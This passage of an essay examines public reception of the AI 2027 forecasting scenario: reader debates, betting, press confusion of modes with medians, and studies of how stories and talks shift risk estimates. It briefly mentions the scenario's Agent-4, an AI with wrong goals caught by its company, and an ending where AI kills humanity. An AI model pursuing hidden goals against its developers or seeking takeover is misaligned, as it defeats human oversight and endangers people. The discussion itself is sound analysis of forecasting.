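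Other readers argued with it in detail. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 doesn't resist when OpenBrain locks its shared memory, since it should know by then that the company has caught it. Kokotajlo replied that he had considered this objection before publication but kept the scene because Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics. Another reader wrote a rival timeline in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen, and its reasoning matched Harms's point about surprises. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

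The team also offered bets to sceptics. One of them, Diego Basch, bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Taking the other side makes sense only if you think AI has at least an even chance of reaching that milestone by then. Lifland's median forecast was 2030, so by his own estimate the team had the worse side. Readers can learn something about the authors' beliefs from a bet like this that they can't learn from the narrator, though very few readers make one.

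In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, attacked the race ending. He complained that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI comes to have the wrong goals, then cover the killing of humanity in a few vague paragraphs. He thought moving materials around the world was too slow for extinction to happen by 2030. That is a fair criticism of the ending, but the median forecasts behind the scenario were already later than the story's dates, so ruling out extinction by 2030 doesn't refute them.

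### How a likeliest year became a deadline

In January 2026 several newspapers and magazines reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), as reposted on a blog, opens with the claim that he had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, nearly everyone dies in only one of the two endings, more than three years after that date.

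The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It objected that articles in the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied it had been confident about 2027, and that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new medians. That comparison makes a forecast seem to move even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. The group also published its authors' past medians for AGI, which show how much their forecasts had changed.

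| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Journalists were right that the authors now expected AGI later. But Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, while Inc. reported a shift from 2027 to 2034. The 2034 date probably came from the group's forecasting website, which then showed results based on Lifland's assumptions. Several newspapers mistook these for Kokotajlo's view.

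The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was less accurate in its headline than in its text. The headline attributed the warning to an expert in a "doom timeline", but it came from Fazl Barez of Oxford, who had no part in the timeline and told the newspaper that he disagreed with it. The headline also left out his condition that AI could be the last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe. Further down, the article correctly described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) also noted that 2027 had never been the certainty many people assumed, under a headline about a "doomsayer" who had changed his mind.

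Kokotajlo's group is partly to blame for the simple reading. The scenario's title is a year, and Kokotajlo encouraged that reading when he first promoted it. He told a New York Times columnist, in an interview reprinted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", although his median was already 2028. The columnist called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction" but reported that the group expected AI to surpass human intelligence within two to three years. The group later admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. It had added its note on modes and medians to the website about six weeks before the January articles, but the note evidently didn't prevent them.

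Some people who wrote about the scenario didn't treat it as a firm prediction. In The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a science blogger wrote that the text "explores (or 'predicts')" an AI explosion, which suggests he wasn't sure which it did. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog didn't expect everything to happen so fast but thought even a tenth of it would change the world. Such readers seem to doubt the dates but accept the general direction, as some investors did with the Citrini memo.

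The group behind *AI 2027* responded differently to later changes in its forecasts than the press had to the January ones. In the subtitle of his April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers that the group had promised to revise its forecasts "in both directions". By August the group judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. If that pace held from the scenario's publication onwards, the events it dates to October 2027 would happen during 2028.

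### From 2027 to 2040

The title of *AI 2040* caused another misunderstanding. Twyman had already noticed the group's later forecasts and become less anxious. He took the new scenario for another revision, "a grand total change of thirteen years for those keeping count". He asked whether the urgency of *AI 2027* had been an accidental bait and switch, and decided it hadn't. He had hoped for cures for cancer and ageing by 2030, and now expected them in his seventies and eighties.

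Twyman knew that the good outcome depended on leaders making wise choices, and he accurately described the international deal at the centre of the plan, but he still wrote that "the forecast has changed". He may therefore have seen the label and still treated the year as the group's new date. The year is flexible even within the plan. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the AIs in the story begin to build superintelligence soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that the world should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe.

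Alexander hoped readers would use the plan as a minimum standard, and ask whether a politician's AI proposal would lead to an outcome as good. But on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's new scenario, a member called huw wondered whom such texts were for, since policymakers don't care about the scenario's stranger ideas. Toby Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff read them. He also thought that Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo if *AI 2027* didn't exist. On that view, a scenario can influence politics by making its authors better known, whatever readers believe about its dates.

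### Experiments on stories about the reader's own life

Nobody recorded what readers thought before reading the scenarios, so published reactions can't show how many changed their minds. Two recent studies measured changes in opinion, but neither used a dated AI scenario.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. A participant fills in a form about herself. The program uses her answers to write the opening of the story, predicts how that future would affect her and drafts a plot. As she continues the story, it suggests the next few words whenever she pauses, which she can accept or ignore.

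The team ran two experiments and registered its hypotheses in advance. In the first, some of the 1,007 participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the second, some of the 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert-written story and with people who used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The expert-written story in the satellite study was a NATO workshop scenario about daily life after an attack, the closest thing in either experiment to a published AI scenario.

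The researchers measured how close participants felt the issue was to their own lives and what they thought governments should do about it. The table shows the program's advantage in standard deviations.

| Compared with | Closeness, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Attitudes, science funding | Attitudes, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
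| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The program made science funding and satellite security feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes toward them much less reliably. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Opinions about AI may have been as easy to change as those about satellite security when *AI 2027* came out, but they have probably become firmer since.

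Participants' comments show why detail can fail. The 14-month wait helped some people imagine the consequences, but others rejected the whole story because they didn't believe the number. In the satellite study, 29 of the 78 people who gave a substantive complaint found the story implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still moved more in that study. Some participants also became so interested in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy.

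Participants' sense of control over the story was unrelated to their attitudes and only weakly related to closeness. The study didn't vary control, however, so this is weak evidence against Dai and Huang's proposal for a scenario in which readers make the decisions. All measurements were taken immediately after the story. Neither main measure covered how likely participants thought the event was, so they could have felt that a satellite attack would affect them badly and still thought it improbable.

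### A talk about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked about probability and about AI. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

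About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
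|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. The drop among experts came from only two people.

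The study has serious limits as evidence about scenarios. It tested a talk and a discussion, not a story. It had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed if the audience had heard a different speaker or just answered the same question twice. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are also unusual. Their median estimate beforehand was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

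Still, the people who knew least changed most, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same pattern for closeness. If readers of scenarios behave similarly, published reactions understate the effect of *AI 2027*, because people who write about AI usually know something about it. Tetlock's exercise is a reason for caution, because his open-minded experts made their largest errors in their own speciality. The comparison is imperfect, though, since he asked them to think through many outcomes, while the Harvard audience heard a case for one.

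### Testing the narrator

None of these studies changed the narrator of an AI scenario while keeping its events the same. An experiment could do this with four versions of a story of about 3,000 words: one told by an all-knowing narrator, one by a historian in 2040, one by an AI in the first person, and one with two endings. The dates, figures and events would be identical, except for the extra events in the second ending. The main comparison should therefore use questions about the parts of the story that all four versions share, including the first ending. The researchers would also have to choose events that the AI could plausibly know about, or its version would leave out things that the others include.

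Every version would begin with the same short preface, in which the authors call the story a scenario, give the year of its main event as their mode and a later year as their median, and put the chance of the shared ending at, say, 15 per cent. Afterwards participants would answer three sets of questions:

- how many of 100 possible futures contain the shared ending, and how many contain the whole story;
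- what the preface said about the authors' median year and their probability for the ending;
- four weeks later, how likely the ending seems and in which year they expect the main event.

Readers make the conjunction error when they judge a whole story more probable than its ending alone. The mistake of January 2026 was to remember a forecast's mode as its median.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups, the usual formula is

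n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Four versions allow six comparisons between pairs, which raises the risk of a false alarm. A stricter threshold for each comparison corrects for this but requires more people. The table assumes that people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

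| Difference to detect | In percentage points | People per version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | About 6 | About 300 | About 1,200 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | About 1,570 | About 6,300 |
| 0.10, with the stricter threshold | 2.5 | About 2,420 | About 9,700 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues planned their experiments to detect a difference of 0.23. First-person health stories had an advantage of about 0.10 over third-person ones, so the narrator's effect on a forecast may be just as small. If a quarter of the participants didn't return after four weeks, the strictest design would need to start with about 12,900 people. That is a lot of people to detect a difference of 2.5 points, so a sensible first study would use about 300 per version. If it found no effect, that would suggest the narrator doesn't move estimates by more than several points, which would still be useful to a writer choosing between narrators.

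With only one story, the historian's version might seem more convincing because of one good paragraph, so several writers should each write all four versions of a different set of events. The researchers could also ask participants to describe the story to a friend in two sentences, and count how many mention that it is a scenario or that its date is uncertain. Most people who heard of *AI 2027* in January 2026 probably heard a description of about that length.
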